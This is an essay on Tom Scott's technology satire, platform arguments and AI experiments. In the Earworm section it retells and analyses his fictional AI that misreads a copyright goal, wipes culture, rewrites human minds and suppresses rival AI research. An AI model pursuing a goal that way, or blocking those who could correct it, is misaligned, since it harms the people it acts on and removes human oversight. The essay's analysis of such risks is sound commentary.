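# Tom Scott on technology, platforms and AI, 2012 to 2023

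## Science fiction about companies, law and runaway software, 2012 to 2018

Tom Scott is an English presenter, podcaster and former web developer, best known for the YouTube channel that carries his name. He grew up in Mansfield, Nottinghamshire, and studied linguistics and English language at the University of York. He first got into the newspapers with a website he made in 2004, when he was 19. The British government had sent every household a leaflet about emergencies, and Scott parodied the accompanying website with advice on surviving a zombie apocalypse. The Cabinet Office demanded that he delete the parody, and he wrote back politely refusing. Scott opened his YouTube channel in 2006 and found a wide audience after 2014 with short factual videos about language, places, science and computing.

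Alongside his videos, Scott has written short science fiction and given talks about automation, how companies and laws control technology, and the pace of change. In 2018 he told a story in which an AI overruns the world. His early work therefore only partly fits the usual account, in which he moved from satire and scepticism to unease with a February 2023 video essay, "I tried using AI. It scared me."

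The Singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence or mind uploading changes life in ways no one can predict. Mind uploading is the imagined copying of a person's mind into a computer, where it keeps running. According to *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on physics and free will, people who expect the Singularity compare it with the first appearance of life or the invention of writing, and think it is perhaps 50 to 200 years away.

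A platform is a company's online service, such as YouTube, where other people publish or trade under the company's rules. Its recommendation algorithm is the software that chooses what each user sees next, usually by predicting what they will watch. Automated copyright matching software compares uploads with a library of registered works and applies the penalty the owner has chosen. A misspecified goal is an instruction that a machine carries out as written, with results its makers did not want. A large language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next, which can answer questions and write code. Generative AI is the wider class of AI that produces text, images, sound or video.

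### "Welcome to Life"

Scott's 2012 short film is subtitled "the singularity, ruined by lawyers". The most detailed summary is *YMMV / Tom Scott*, a page on the fan-written wiki TV Tropes. The viewer takes the place of someone who has just died and whose mind a company has restarted as a computer simulation. When the customer begins to panic, the system calms them down. It then presents a long list of terms of service, and a customer who rejects them immediately ceases to exist.

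The order matters because the company adjusts the person's mind before asking for their consent.

In return, the customer gets plenty to do, a simulated body to alter at will, and contact with living relatives. But many of the attractions are open only to the rich, and this customer can afford only tier three, which is funded by advertising. Advertisements will appear throughout the simulated world, and the company may also edit the customer's mind to prefer the sponsors' products. Advertisers ordinarily pay for a chance to change people's preferences, but this company could sell them the change itself.

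Under the small print, when the servers are busy, the company may slow down or switch off the more demanding mental processes, including creativity, subconscious thought and self-awareness. It will also "adjust" any patterns of thought that conflict with certain legal rulings. The customer remembers copyrighted songs, films and books, and must pay a licence fee to keep those memories. The customer cannot afford the fee, so the company deletes them before the new life begins.

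The copyright scene has a logic to it, which Techdirt's *How Copyright Would Make The 'Singularity' Infringement If It Ever Arrived* (2012) picked up within weeks. A song in somebody's head infringes nothing. Once a company stores that head as data, the song is on a server, and a copy on a server is the sort of thing copyright law has rules about. Scott changes nothing in the law to get to the horrible result. He only moves the memory to a place where the existing rules can reach it. (His factual case on copyright came later, and is a good deal less gloomy.)

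In this plot the copying works, the customer wakes up, and every injury comes from the price list or the contract. Scott spends no time on whether uploading is possible, a question that occupies people who take the idea seriously. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, for example, addresses what about the physical universe would make uploading a fantasy, if it is one. Techdirt called the Singularity "somewhat wacky" and enjoyed the film anyway, which suggests that viewers don't have to believe in uploading for the satire to work. The technology still matters to the story because it widens what an owner can do to a customer. Uploading lets the company enforce terms, such as throttling a customer's brain, that would otherwise be empty.

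Boing Boing (2012) recognised in Scott's film the licence agreement that people click past when they install software, and compared the terms with the non-negotiable ones of social media sites. Both Boing Boing and io9's *After the Singularity, heaven will be filled with pop-up ads* named two novels behind the film, Jim Munroe's *Everyone in Silico*, which has a corporate-sponsored afterlife, and Rudy Rucker's *Postsingular*. Eight years later Amazon's comedy series "Upload" used much the same premise, with companies that edit, slow down or delete the dead according to their payment plan. JURIST (2021), a legal news site, treated the series as a problem in copyright, contract and human rights law. Scott's film is full of copyright and contract law, but human rights law never helps the customer, and the lawyers in the subtitle all seem to work for the company.

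### Jokes in working software

Two weeks before Boing Boing shared the film, Scott had made a similar joke as a working website, Klouchebag.com. It parodied Klout, a San Francisco company that scored people's influence on social media. Digiday's *Meet the Guy Who Thinks You Might be a 'Klouchebag'* describes Scott as a 27-year-old freelance web developer. He read about Klout in *Wired* on a Thursday and put the parody online the next day, 27 April 2012. In Adweek's *Meet the Man Responsible for Klouchebag.com*, Scott says the site took a couple of hours of his spare time.

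Klouchebag rated how obnoxious a Twitter account was on a scale from 0 to 100. Slate (2012) set out the formula, called "ARSE": anger, retweets, social apps (such as announcing one's location on Foursquare) and English usage, where capitals and exclamation marks counted against the account. In his notes on the site, Scott called the result "about as scientific as Klout's own measurements". A working score made the point better than an essay would, because people who laughed at Scott's arbitrary weights had reason to doubt Klout's too.

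Scott's next project was about a real product, Facebook's Graph Search. The company was introducing it in January 2013, and it let people search for members by combining facts those members had left public, such as their likes, home towns and relatives. Scott had early access and found it "so creepy that I've started this Tumblr to document it", as Search Engine Land's *New Tumblr Blog Raises Privacy Concerns Over Facebook Graph Search* reported. The blog, "Actual Facebook Graph Searches", was a handful of screenshots. New Statesman (2013) described one search for married people who liked prostitutes; another click brought up a list of their spouses.

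Scott stopped the blog after one day and a quarter of a million visitors. His closing post, *What A Difference A Day Makes*, is milder than the screenshots. He wrote that the people in the results were not stupid, just as a driver isn't stupid for not knowing when a mechanic is overcharging, and that most of them would never come to harm. He thought the danger came less from strangers making joke searches than from people you know, and proposed a "bitter ex test": could someone who hates you ruin your life with this information? A lot of the public data failed the test. Scott also imagined readers deciding a few months later that they had overreacted, and left open whether they would be right. Facebook dropped most of the search patterns in December 2014, according to Privacy International's *Facebook introduces Graph Search*, though there is no evidence linking the decision to the blog.

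In June 2014 Scott and Natalie Gray, a friend from student radio, announced Emojli, a social network on which people could send only emoji. It was a joke about the single-purpose apps then attracting money and press, such as Yo, which sent the word "Yo". Over 70,000 people reserved a username, so, as Gray and Scott put it on the project's website, they actually had to make it. They spent two months of their spare time building the app and launched it on 29 August. Fortune (2015) called the press coverage a "frenzy", and *Wired* announced "the emoji-only social network you've been waiting for".

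More than 60,000 people downloaded Emojli, a joke social network, but very few used it. Gray and Scott turned down investors who wanted equity and the founders' continued work. They closed the network on 30 July 2015 and deleted every account and message, as UK data protection law required.

### One line of code

The bitter ex also appears in Scott's next piece of fiction, "Single Point of Failure: The (Fictional) Day Google Forgot To Check Passwords", a thirteen-minute talk he gave at a conference called GeekyConf. He put it on YouTube on 16 January 2014, according to the date in *Single Point of Failure* (2023), an entry in the online episode database TheTVDB. Scott recounts the fictional disaster as if it were history.

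In Amara's transcript of *Single Point of Failure*, five Google engineers can approve changes to the company's most critical code. On the afternoon of 4 July, with most of the American staff away, one of them, Maria Christensen, adds the line "Return true" at the top of the function that checks logins, so that it accepts any password without running its checks. She overrides the warnings, and within about three minutes the change has reached Google's data centres around the world. She logs in to her colleagues' accounts and remotely wipes their phones by reporting them stolen, before anyone can react. Then she emails a manifesto to the press and leaves for the airport.

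Most of the damage happens outside Google. Websites let users reset a forgotten password by email, so anyone who can read a person's email can take over nearly everything else they have online. Scott sorts the public into three groups: defenders, who rush to move their accounts; amateur detectives, who read their partners' messages and search histories; and "burners", who destroy whatever they can reach. Google restores its own data from backups, but many small sites have none, and the old message boards never recover. After half an hour engineers are pulling plugs out of data centres, and after two hours somebody manages a proper shutdown.

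Partway through the story, Scott addresses the objection that this could not happen. He tells the audience that Dropbox, a file storage service with 175 million users, had this bug for three hours in 2011, and avoided serious harm because the person who found it told only the company. The chain of password resets is also realistic, since most websites work that way. Scott does have to assume a lone engineer whom no second person or automatic check can stop, but that is also his subject, as the title indicates.

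Christensen wanted to turn a million people into whistleblowers, and thousands of real scandals do leak. Surprisingly, none of them makes the news, because there are too many at once and people care more about whether their partner has seen their browser history. A year later Gmail has as many users as before, since changing an email address is a nuisance. The users go back to the company for the same reason the dead customer accepts the terms, as both find leaving worse than staying. Scott concludes that it takes more than one point of failure to change the world. This is an oddly consoling end to a story about the collapse of the world's passwords, and it is hard to classify as either scepticism or unease.

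Later that year Scott made a factual argument about the same weakness in "Why Electronic Voting is a BAD Idea", a video for the computer science channel Computerphile that TheTVDB dates to 18 December 2014. Jenny Watson, head of the UK's Electoral Commission, argued for electronic voting in the *Guardian* the same year, according to King's College London's *Handout 2 (E-Voting)*. Gizmodo's *This Is Why Electronic Voting Is a Bad Idea Right Now* summarises Scott's objection as being that elections rest on anonymity and trust, and digital voting provides too little of either. Anonymity also makes trust harder to establish. A bank can trace a disputed payment because it knows who paid whom, but a secret ballot rules out such a record, so voters have to trust the count without it. Electronic voting also makes fraud easier to carry out on a large scale. Paper votes are spread across thousands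 of places, and a fraudster has to cheat in each one separately, whereas a single altered program can affect every vote it handles, much as Christensen's one line opened every account. Pack made this point when he reposted the video in *Why electronic voting is still a bad idea*, citing a parliamentary committee's finding that dispersed paper voting protects the UK from foreign interference. Truthout's *A Terrible Idea* extended Scott's case to paper ballots scanned by machine, where it is weaker because officials can still recount the paper.

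### Earworm

By 2018 Scott had a series for such stories, with a fast-forward symbol in place of a title. TV Tropes describes the videos as coming from several possible futures in which technology has outpaced society. In one, which opens with the disclaimer "Not the future, just a future," a prank-channel host steals a roommate's brain backup, torments it in a simulated world for laughs, and gives copies to his followers. The story uses the same technology as "Welcome to Life", but here a platform's users control it.

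"The Artificial Intelligence That Deleted A Century" is a six-minute entry in the same series, dated 6 December 2018 on TheTVDB. Its narrator explains why humanity forgot more than a hundred years of popular culture in the last week of December 2028. The step-by-step plot summary on TwinMind, a service that summarises recordings with AI, matches the TV Tropes retelling on the main points.

In the story, engineers at a video-streaming company build a system called Earworm to remove copyrighted material from their service with as little disruption as possible. The European Union supplies a master database of protected sound, video and text. The engineers use an experimental framework for general AI, although a narrow matching tool would have been enough, and they have used venture capital to buy far more computing power than the job needs. They have little experience, no safety procedures and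 no ethicist. On the Friday evening before the Christmas break, they switch Earworm on and go home.

After one day, Earworm is more intelligent than a human being. Four hours later it is ten times more intelligent, and ten minutes after that it is too intelligent for any useful comparison. During this time, people stop being able to understand the log files that might have explained the increase.

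In Earworm's instructions, the engineers used "our system" to mean their website, but Earworm interprets it as the entire world apart from itself. On 27 December a microfabrication plant in Arizona releases the first "mites", self-copying machines so small that billions would fit in a pixel. They spread everywhere and link up into an invisible network. They overwrite computer files, erase optical discs, scramble magnetic tape and disks, and rearrange the ink in books and sheet music until it is unreadable. Then they remove the works from people's memories. Everyone still knows that the Beatles, J. K. Rowling and George Lucas were famous, but nobody can recall any of their work.

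A few people near the plant die or suffer brain damage in the early stages, and Earworm learns from this that death is disruptive. It also needs people alive for the passwords and encryption methods they remember. From then on, the mites calm anyone who becomes distressed by adjusting their thoughts, and they pay special attention to technical people who might devise a defence. Only another AI of comparable power could oppose Earworm, so it steers AI researchers towards other projects and removes their desire to start again. Once people are calm, it begins turning the asteroid belt into probes to continue its task in the rest of the universe. TV Tropes interprets the video itself as Earworm's work, which it can release because people will not mind knowing.

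TV Tropes calls the story a new take on the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. In it, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, because the goal has no limit. Both machines are indifferent to people, not malicious. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) points out that serious writers on AI risk stress this danger, whereas Hollywood shows robot armies. Scott's machine differs in two ways. Its goal is one that a real company might set, close to the copyright matching that platforms already run, and it includes a safety clause that works. Because the engineers asked for minimal disruption, humanity survives, with machines in people's heads to keep them content.

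Scott argues for some of these steps and simply assumes others. The misspecified goal is the best argued. Any colleague would know what "our system" meant, but a machine has only the words to work from, and the engineers who could have caught the mistake were on holiday. Much of what follows makes sense given the goal. A system that must keep works deleted without fuss has good reason to calm people down and to head off a rival that might restore the files. It would have reason to stop rivals from interfering whatever its goal was, so the suppression of AI research is more than a plot device.

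The change from copyright filter to superintelligence has no such support. The story gives times of day but no mechanism, and the narrator avoids having to give one because the log files are unreadable. The mites are also convenient for the plot. Christmas Day 2028 is a Monday, so Earworm has about five days to invent them and get a factory to build them. In *Avoiding an AI-imposed Taylor's Version of all music history*, Collins and Grierson (2024) estimate, half in jest, what it would cost for an AI to replace all recorded music with Taylor Swift covers. They reckon that a million computers could convert a commercial catalogue of 100 million songs in under two hours, using about $26,667 of electricity. Tracking down copies in the physical world would cost far more and take far longer. Their estimate leaves out the break-in, but it helps show which part of Scott's story is fantasy. He could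 have had the servers wiped by fairly ordinary means, and needs the mites only for paper, plastic and brains.

The instruction to minimise disruption also seems to give Earworm a reason to choose the narrower meaning of "our system", under which it would disrupt only one website. Scott needs Earworm to interpret "our system" broadly but follow the instruction about disruption strictly. Perhaps deletion took priority and the instruction about disruption only limited the method. The plot would then work, but only if the engineers were unlucky in their wording twice.

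Still, the story is not hostile to AI in general. TwinMind's summary includes a loss unrelated to music or films. A different AI might have made a paradise on Earth, but Earworm has made sure that nobody will build one, or be angry about it.

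## Arguments about platforms and first tests of AI, 2019 to 2022

### "There Is No Algorithm for Truth"

In 2019, the year after he told the fictional story Earworm, Scott gave a talk about YouTube's recommendation algorithm, a real piece of software that follows its instructions with results many people dislike. He spoke at the Royal Institution, a London organisation that puts on public science lectures. Class Central, a catalogue of online courses, lists the talk as *There is No Algorithm for Truth*, with the subtitle "Science Communication in the Age of Social Media". Another of its entries describes the theme as the tension between view counts and truth.

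Many people were already worried about where YouTube's recommendations led. In March 2018 the programmer Willison (2018) had shared a passage suggesting that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalising instruments of the 21st century". That complaint still allows that YouTube could recommend better videos. Scott's title goes further, because it implies that software cannot detect the quality everyone wants it to favour.

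Recommendation algorithms are trained on records of what viewers do, and use them to predict what viewers will do next. YouTube can record which video someone picks from a row, how many minutes they stay, and whether they start another one afterwards, so the company finds out almost at once whether the predictions were right. In a thesis on such systems, Tomkins contrasts human recommenders, who balance several motives, with software that has the single preset goal of keeping the user there.

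Those records don't show whether a video is true. An accurate video about vaccines and a false one can have the same viewing time and equally happy comments. Likes don't help, since they measure approval. A company could hire fact-checkers and train software to predict their verdicts, but it would have an algorithm for what the fact-checkers think. Somebody would still have to choose the fact-checkers and settle their disagreements. In that sense the title is right, even though software can do much of the checking.

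The talk also deals with presenters like Scott himself. Viewers who watch the same person talk to a camera every week come to feel that they know the presenter, who has never heard of them. Social scientists call this a parasocial relationship. It affects belief because trust in a likeable person easily spreads to subjects that person knows nothing about. It also helps presenters, because fans come back and a system that rewards watching will promote the people they come back for.

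Munger, in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, gives more weight to presenters than to software. (Wojcicki ran YouTube for most of this period.) He thinks the algorithm efficiently matches videos with a demand that already exists. One of his examples is Caleb, a lonely young man who found people making videos that appealed to someone like him, though he had not gone looking for far-right politics. On this view, a better algorithm would have helped Caleb only a little.

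If the data doesn't contain information about what is true, improving the same software won't add it. YouTube can still give the software a different goal, remove videos that its staff judge harmful, or recommend less. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that platforms should be responsible for what they recommend, much as a newspaper is responsible for what it prints. The witness said that no company could hire enough people to watch everything users upload, but that YouTube does not have to suggest other videos beside each one. Scott's argument is compatible with a rule that treats promoting a video differently from hosting it.

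Later evidence weakens the fear of radicalisation more than it weakens Scott's thesis. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* reports that the algorithm does not lead the vast majority of users to extremist videos, although it does push them into a slightly narrower range of political content. An algorithm that led even fewer users to extremist videos could still recommend a well-made video that makes false claims about physics.

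### The copyright video

In 2020 Scott made a much longer argument about YouTube, and this time he partly defended the company. The video lasts 42 minutes and 29 seconds, and its conclusion is in its title, which TwinMind gives as *YouTube's copyright system isn't broken. The world's is*.

YouTube automates copyright enforcement because people upload so much video. The Wilson Quarterly's *YouTube's Private Little Law* put uploads at more than 400,000 hours a day and estimated that just watching them would take over 50,000 people working full time. Each person would spend an entire eight-hour shift watching, with no time to look anything up.

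The software that does this is called Content ID. A rights holder registers a work by giving YouTube a copy, known as a reference file. Content ID compares each uploaded video with all the reference files, moment by moment, according to a YouTube talk quoted in *YouTube vs. Fair Use*, a post on Coding Horror, a programmer's blog. Uploading the same video again doesn't help. The post also describes a frustrated uploader who tried one change to the soundtrack after another, hoping to find some that the software would miss.

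A match produces a claim, which does whatever the rights holder has chosen in advance: block the video, leave it up and send the advertising income to the rights holder, or only collect viewing figures. A few seconds of a song can therefore cost someone the earnings from a long video. The uploader can dispute the claim, but the rights holder reviews the dispute first. If the rights holder rejects it, the uploader can appeal, and the rights holder must then either drop the claim or send YouTube a formal legal request to remove the video. A successful request puts a "strike" on the uploader's channel, and three strikes can close it. The case goes to court only if the uploader contests the removal and the rights holder sues.

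Scott blames copyright law for these problems. The designer and writer Rendle, in *The world's copyright system is broken*, summarises his argument that lawmakers wrote the rules for giant companies and their lawyers, at a time when reaching millions of people required a publisher. Now anyone with a phone can reach millions without having a legal department. Scott defends YouTube on the grounds that, without Content ID, rights holders would have to enforce their rights through takedown requests and lawsuits. Losing a month's advertising money to a mistaken claim is infuriating, but defending a lawsuit could ruin the same person even if they won.

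Scott argues that copyright lasts too long. Someone who invents something that changes the world gets a patent for 20 years, after which anyone may make it more cheaply. Someone who writes a song has rights for life, and their heirs get another 70 years, which Scott calls "ridiculous". If a songwriter writes a hit at 25 and dies at 85, the copyright lasts 130 years. He proposes a limit of 50 years at most.

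The comparison with patents is slightly unfair because a patent stops other people from using an invention even if they came up with it independently. Copyright covers only a particular work, so nobody needs permission to write another song about heartbreak. A right that blocks less can reasonably last longer, but it is hard to see how that justifies 130 years, most of them after the songwriter could benefit.

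Scott's stronger argument is about orphaned works, obscure works whose copyright owners nobody can trace. Archives can't get a licence to copy them, so many will decay before the copyright runs out. In the Earworm story, machines delete a century of culture in a few days on behalf of copyright owners. Copyright law causes part of the same loss by making archives wait.

But a fifty-year limit would do little for most of the people who complain about Content ID. A critic who loses income over a clip from a recent film would still lose it. The critic needs fair use, the rule in American law that lets people use parts of a work without permission for purposes such as criticism and parody, and the best reply to Scott starts from that rule.

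A white paper from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, argues that the law already protects critics but YouTube's private system takes that protection away. The paper, based partly on the experiences of the video critics hbomberguy, Todd in the Shadows and Lindsay Ellis, concludes that fair use has no practical effect on YouTube, and that creators can neither meaningfully challenge the system nor leave it. Its author, who spent a year on the research, repeated the case against filters in the Gizmodo article *YouTube's Copyright Filter Is Crushing Video Critique*.

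Scott's talk, which argues that there is no algorithm for truth, helps to explain why. Content ID can measure how closely two recordings resemble each other, but fair use depends largely on what somebody is using the clip for, and Content ID can't determine that from the resemblance.

Rights holders have a different objection. Coding Horror's older post *YouTube: The Big Copyright Lie* argued that the typical clip on the site fails the two most important tests of fair use, and that YouTube had built its business on other people's work while paying lip service to copyright. Anyone who accepts that argument will see Content ID as overdue. The post doesn't dispute, however, that copyright law may be broken.

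*Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, a study of videos in which YouTubers complain about enforcement, partly supports Scott, describing regulations that favour large corporate rights holders as the background to platforms' policies. EFF likewise thought YouTube had written its report on copyright figures for the first half of 2021 mainly to calm film studios and record labels. Scott is right about where the pressure comes from, but his defence of the details is less convincing, because no law obliges YouTube to send a dispute to the claimant first. YouTubers who dislike that arrangement also have few alternatives. Plagiarism Today's *We Need to Rethink YouTube* (2021) named a few established outfits, such as *Escapist Magazine*, that favoured video on their own sites, but found no good equivalent for everyone else.

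In April 2020, Scott made a lighter video about dependence on a platform. Its title gives the video's view count, so a program has to keep reading the count and updating the title, which it can do only while YouTube lets outside programs do both. TheTVDB's *This Video Has 72,234,419+ Views* (2023) records one of these counts, along with Scott's promise to explain "why it used to be easier to make that work".

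### Suitcases, titles and a digital puppet

That same spring Scott tested a language model, more or less as an afterthought, in his video "The Sentences Computers Can't Understand, But Humans Can". VoiceTube, a site for people learning English, posted a transcript on 1 April 2020. The video is about the Winograd schema, a kind of sentence that the computer scientist Terry Winograd proposed in 1972. In "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too big", people understand that "it" means the trophy, although grammatically it could also mean the suitcase. They have to know that suitcases hold things and that a large object won't fit inside a smaller one.

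One of Winograd's own examples also requires some knowledge of politics. City councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared violence or advocated revolution, and "they" means the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators in the second. Researchers at New York University had assembled 150 such puzzles as a test. Scott said of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa that "most of that code sucks right now", and explained that they often just picked out keywords and the words around them, which does not help with the puzzle about the trophy and the suitcase.

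Scott had finished the video when he learned of a new version of GPT-2, OpenAI's large language model. He expected commenters to ask about it, so he added an interruption from "Future Tom". Using a version set up as a fantasy adventure game, he told it to create a suitcase and a trophy, then to put the suitcase in the trophy. In the reply, the player closed their eyes, pulled a gun from a jacket and took aim, and Scott's verdict on machine learning was "uh, not yet!"

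The test was hardly fair, because Scott never asked GPT-2 what "it" referred to, and a program for making up adventures tends to produce guns. He did show that the model could lose track of two objects almost immediately, which was a real weakness and a good joke. He ended by joking that computers' command of language "remains 10 years away", as it had been for decades, but he had also said that computers lacked human breadth of knowledge "at least, for now".

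Others dropped the qualification. *The Sentences Computers Can't Understand* (2021), a post on the education blog Curmudgucation, argued that AI cannot read and can only check whether symbols fit the patterns in its examples, and then recommended the video. The blogger concluded that software should not mark essays. Whether or not AI can truly read, the practical limit no longer holds. Current models easily handle sentences like Winograd's, and when Willison gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a link to a YouTube video, it returned a summary and a full transcript with accurate timestamps.

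GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, came out in 2020. A commenter on the blog post *GPT-Augmented Blogging* recalls two "fun videos" in which Scott had GPT-3 generate titles and scripts for himself and other YouTubers. The post's author, lsusr, tried much the same thing with articles. He gave GPT-3 the titles of his sixteen highest-rated posts and asked for more titles that might become popular. Then he had it write some of the articles, often selecting the best output and sometimes stitching several attempts together.

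The titles impressed people more than the articles did. One reader thought each article was recognizable as "obvious garbage" within a paragraph or two. Another singled out the remark that GPT-3 was better at titles than the author, then learned that GPT-3 had written that remark. A title only has to sound worth clicking on, so a program that has learned the pattern can write good titles whether or not there are true stories to go with them. A maker of factual videos still has most of the work to do after getting a title.

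YouTube has since built a similar idea into the site. Aftermath, a video game publication, collected suggestions from YouTube's AI tool for creators and found that many of them repeated videos the same people had already made. One journalist had already made "basically all these videos", including an interview that the tool had turned into a contest.

For his next experiment, Scott challenged Jordan Harrod, a scientist who makes videos about AI, to build a deepfake, or synthetic video likeness, of him for $100. He published the result in January 2021. According to Halfacree's *Scientist Jordan Harrod Builds an "AI Tom Scott" Deepfake*, GPT-3 wrote a plausible script, a commercial service called Resemble.ai imitated Scott's voice, and the face relied on generative adversarial networks. In these networks, one program produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each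 improves by training against the other.

Scott stressed that he wanted a complete replacement, "an automated digital puppet", rather than a face pasted onto a body double, which Hollywood was already doing. Harrod had plenty to train it on, since Scott had spent years posting clear footage of himself talking. Halfacree found the puppet imperfect but "surprisingly convincing". Scott asked viewers who could do better, or who had a nation state behind them, not to try it on him.

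Three years earlier, for a video of 5 February 2018, he and the mathematician Matt Parker had tried something simpler, swapping faces with software that needed a Windows PC, a powerful graphics card and moderate technical skill. Laughing Squid's *The Ethics of Faceswapping Software* called the results "considerably less than perfect" and reported that Scott expected better and easier tools before long. Harrod's puppet proved him right and, unlike the face swap, did not need another person's performance underneath.

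Scott had planned the 2018 video as a science fiction story about faceswapping and mass blackmail. Then news broke that people were already making unethical videos with such software. In the description on TheTVDB, he says he realised that "the future had arrived faster than I thought".

Scott recorded his surprise at the speed of AI in 2018, two years before he made fun of GPT-2 and five years before the essay in which AI scared him, which differs from the order in the usual account. He was sceptical in the video about sentences, where he doubted that machines would understand language soon, but not after the deepfake, when he asked anyone who could do better than Harrod not to try it on him. In 2018 and 2021 he mostly feared what other people might do with such software. By the time he introduced the later essay in *A lot of good things! Also, I got scared* (Scott, 2023), he was wondering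 how much longer YouTube would be his platform.

### A warehouse full of robots

Scott's film about physical automation contains little scepticism and no alarm. He announced it to his newsletter readers on 5 July in *I counted some robots, and found video from the South Pole* (Scott, 2021), writing, "I visit an automated grocery warehouse and ask: how many robots can you see?" The warehouse, in south-east London, belongs to Ocado, an online grocer. Scott noted in the video's description, preserved on HN Theater's page about the film, that Ocado had not sponsored it and had no editorial control.

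In Ocado's warehouse, about 2,300 wheeled machines run on top of a grid, over stacks of open boxes holding some 58,000 different products. Each machine stops above a stack and lowers a gripper to fetch a box. Ocado has left out the aisles that people would need. TwinMind's *How many robots does it take to run a grocery store?* says that the boxes are stacked up to 21 deep, and that the machines pass each other at up to 14 km/h with a gap of five millimetres. Dorn's *Inside an Enormous Warehouse Where Thousands of Robots Select Items* quotes the company's guide as saying that stock can arrive from a supplier and be in a delivery van within five hours.

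Mechanical arms with 3D cameras can pack many products, and the software avoids putting heavy items on soft ones. People still pack anything very heavy, large or fragile, such as a wine bottle or a bag of crisps.

Scott's question about the number of robots has a serious side. The machines on the grid don't plan their own routes. Ingenia's *Hives of activity*, in an engineering magazine, explains that a central system clears each one to move to a particular place, and that the machine reports when it has left a square so that another can enter. Scott therefore asks whether the warehouse contains 2,300 robots or one robot with 2,300 ways of touching the world, and compares it to a termite colony and to the bacteria in a human gut. (He later admitted in the description that he should probably have put a "might" in the part about bacteria.)

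Viewers discussing the film on the forum Tildes argued about this. One objected that a robot is a physical machine, so the warehouse has one AI controlling a couple of thousand robots. Another replied that an arm is still part of a person even though the brain is somewhere else. They agreed about how Ocado's warehouse works and differed only over what counts as a robot.

According to Ingenia, central clearance keeps the robots from colliding even if one of them stops unexpectedly. On 19 July 2021, two weeks after Scott's film, BBC News reported that a robot fire had led Ocado to cancel thousands of orders. In posts collected by HN Theater, commenters said the fire was at the site Scott had visited and was caused by a collision between robots.

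## The ChatGPT experiment of February 2023

In early 2023, Scott, a programmer by trade, used ChatGPT to write a small program to tidy his email archive. The chatbot, which OpenAI had built on a large language model, was less than three months old. On 13 February he posted a video essay about the experience, "I tried using AI. It scared me." He told his newsletter readers to expect opinion, and "a personal story in video-essay form" that he would ideally have told on a stage.

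### Fixing Gmail in plain English

On the same day, Scott (2023) published the program in *Fixing Gmail labels to attach to messages, not threads* and linked to the whole conversation behind it.

Gmail sorts email with labels, which work roughly like folders, and groups a message and its replies into a thread. When someone labels a message, the whole thread appears to have the label, but Gmail attaches it only to that message. If a reply arrives later and the user archives it, the reply has no label. People who read their mail in Gmail may never notice, but backup programs such as MailStore use the labels to put messages in folders and, depending on the settings, can miss the unlabelled reply.

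Scott used five sentences of ordinary English to tell ChatGPT what the repair program should do. It should look for messages without labels and check the rest of the thread. If the thread had one label, every message in it should get that label. A thread with no labels should get the tag "X-NO-LABEL", and one with several different labels should get "X-LABEL-CONFLICT", so that he could sort those out himself. He wanted the program written in Google Apps Script, Google's system for automating its own products.

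ChatGPT produced a program at once. Before running it, Scott asked for a debug mode that would list the planned changes without making them. The program failed when he ran it because it used a function called getLabels to get the labels of a single message, and Google offers that function only for threads. Scott passed on the error message. ChatGPT apologised, named getThreads as the correct function and rewrote the program around it, but that function didn't exist for messages either.

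The Scholarly Kitchen's *Thinking about ChatGPT and the Future* (2023) helps to explain both mistakes. It uses the writer Ryan North's description of ChatGPT as "a word prediction machine", which also produces invented references to research articles, and then apologies for them, by predicting words. Both function names were plausible guesses. Since Gmail attaches labels to messages, a programmer might well expect a function that gets a message's labels.

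Scott then explained to ChatGPT that scripts can handle labels only for whole threads, even though Gmail attaches them to individual messages. "That's bad design by Google," he wrote, "but it's what we're stuck with." The next version took the labels from the thread, and it ran. It still searched only the inbox, because his first request had told it to. He asked it to find all messages without labels instead, tried the result and wrote, "I'm absolutely amazed, thank you."

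ChatGPT wrote code that worked but explained the new search wrongly, and the error went uncorrected in the conversation. It said the search returned threads that had no labels. If that were true, the program would tag every thread it found "X-NO-LABEL" and never repair anything. According to Scott's page, the search returns threads with *at least one* unlabelled message, so the program can read a label from elsewhere in the thread and apply it to all the messages.

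Scott did catch a different problem. The program counted how many times each label occurred in a thread, and he asked why it didn't simply check how many labels there were. ChatGPT wrote several paragraphs defending the count. Scott pointed out that Google's function returns each label only once, however many messages have it, so every count would be one. He asked for a shorter version without that step and got it. The counting was harmless and would never have produced an error message, so finding it required reading the code and knowing how Google's function behaved.

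The rest of the session resembled an ordinary code review. Scott asked for clearer names, explanatory comments and a limit of twenty threads per run. ChatGPT's first attempt at the limit fetched every matching thread and then processed twenty of them, so Scott told it to request only twenty. One reply stopped in the middle of a line of code.

On his page, Scott says that he wrote a description in English, that ChatGPT "translated that to Google Apps Script", and that he made several changes himself "because it was quicker than asking". Comparing the last version in the conversation with the published one shows some of those changes: he excluded the inbox and unfinished drafts, added a message count to the log and cut the limit to five. He slightly understates his own part. ChatGPT wrote nearly all the code, but Scott found the fault, designed the repair, tested each version and supplied the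 fact about Google's system without which ChatGPT might have kept guessing.

Scott had made a long video on copyright three years earlier, but because of that division of labour he couldn't tell whether he owned the few dozen lines of email housekeeping code. "I am unsure of the copyright status of this," he wrote. OpenAI had said that it would not claim copyright, and Scott gave up his own rights as far as he legally could, but he called the matter "uncharted territory".

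### Why a flawed helper caused dread

Scott was pleased to get a free program out of the session, but according to The Scholarly Kitchen, the email problem also led him to an "existential crisis". ChatGPT had made several mistakes, and he had needed real knowledge to get past them.

The kind of work mattered more to Scott than the mistakes. He had specialised in small programs, such as Klouchebag, that connect to another company's service. When he tested GPT-2 in 2020, he could laugh at a fantasy game that lost track of a suitcase, because the game wasn't doing work he might be paid for. This time he was well placed to judge the work, and it was good enough to use. He added in a postscript that the script wasn't "a one-off fluke". ChatGPT had done even better on a job involving Twitter, getting it "almost right first time". He also remarked that he wouldn't have used anything from ES6, the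 2015 edition of the JavaScript programming language, which suggests that ChatGPT's code was more modern than his own.

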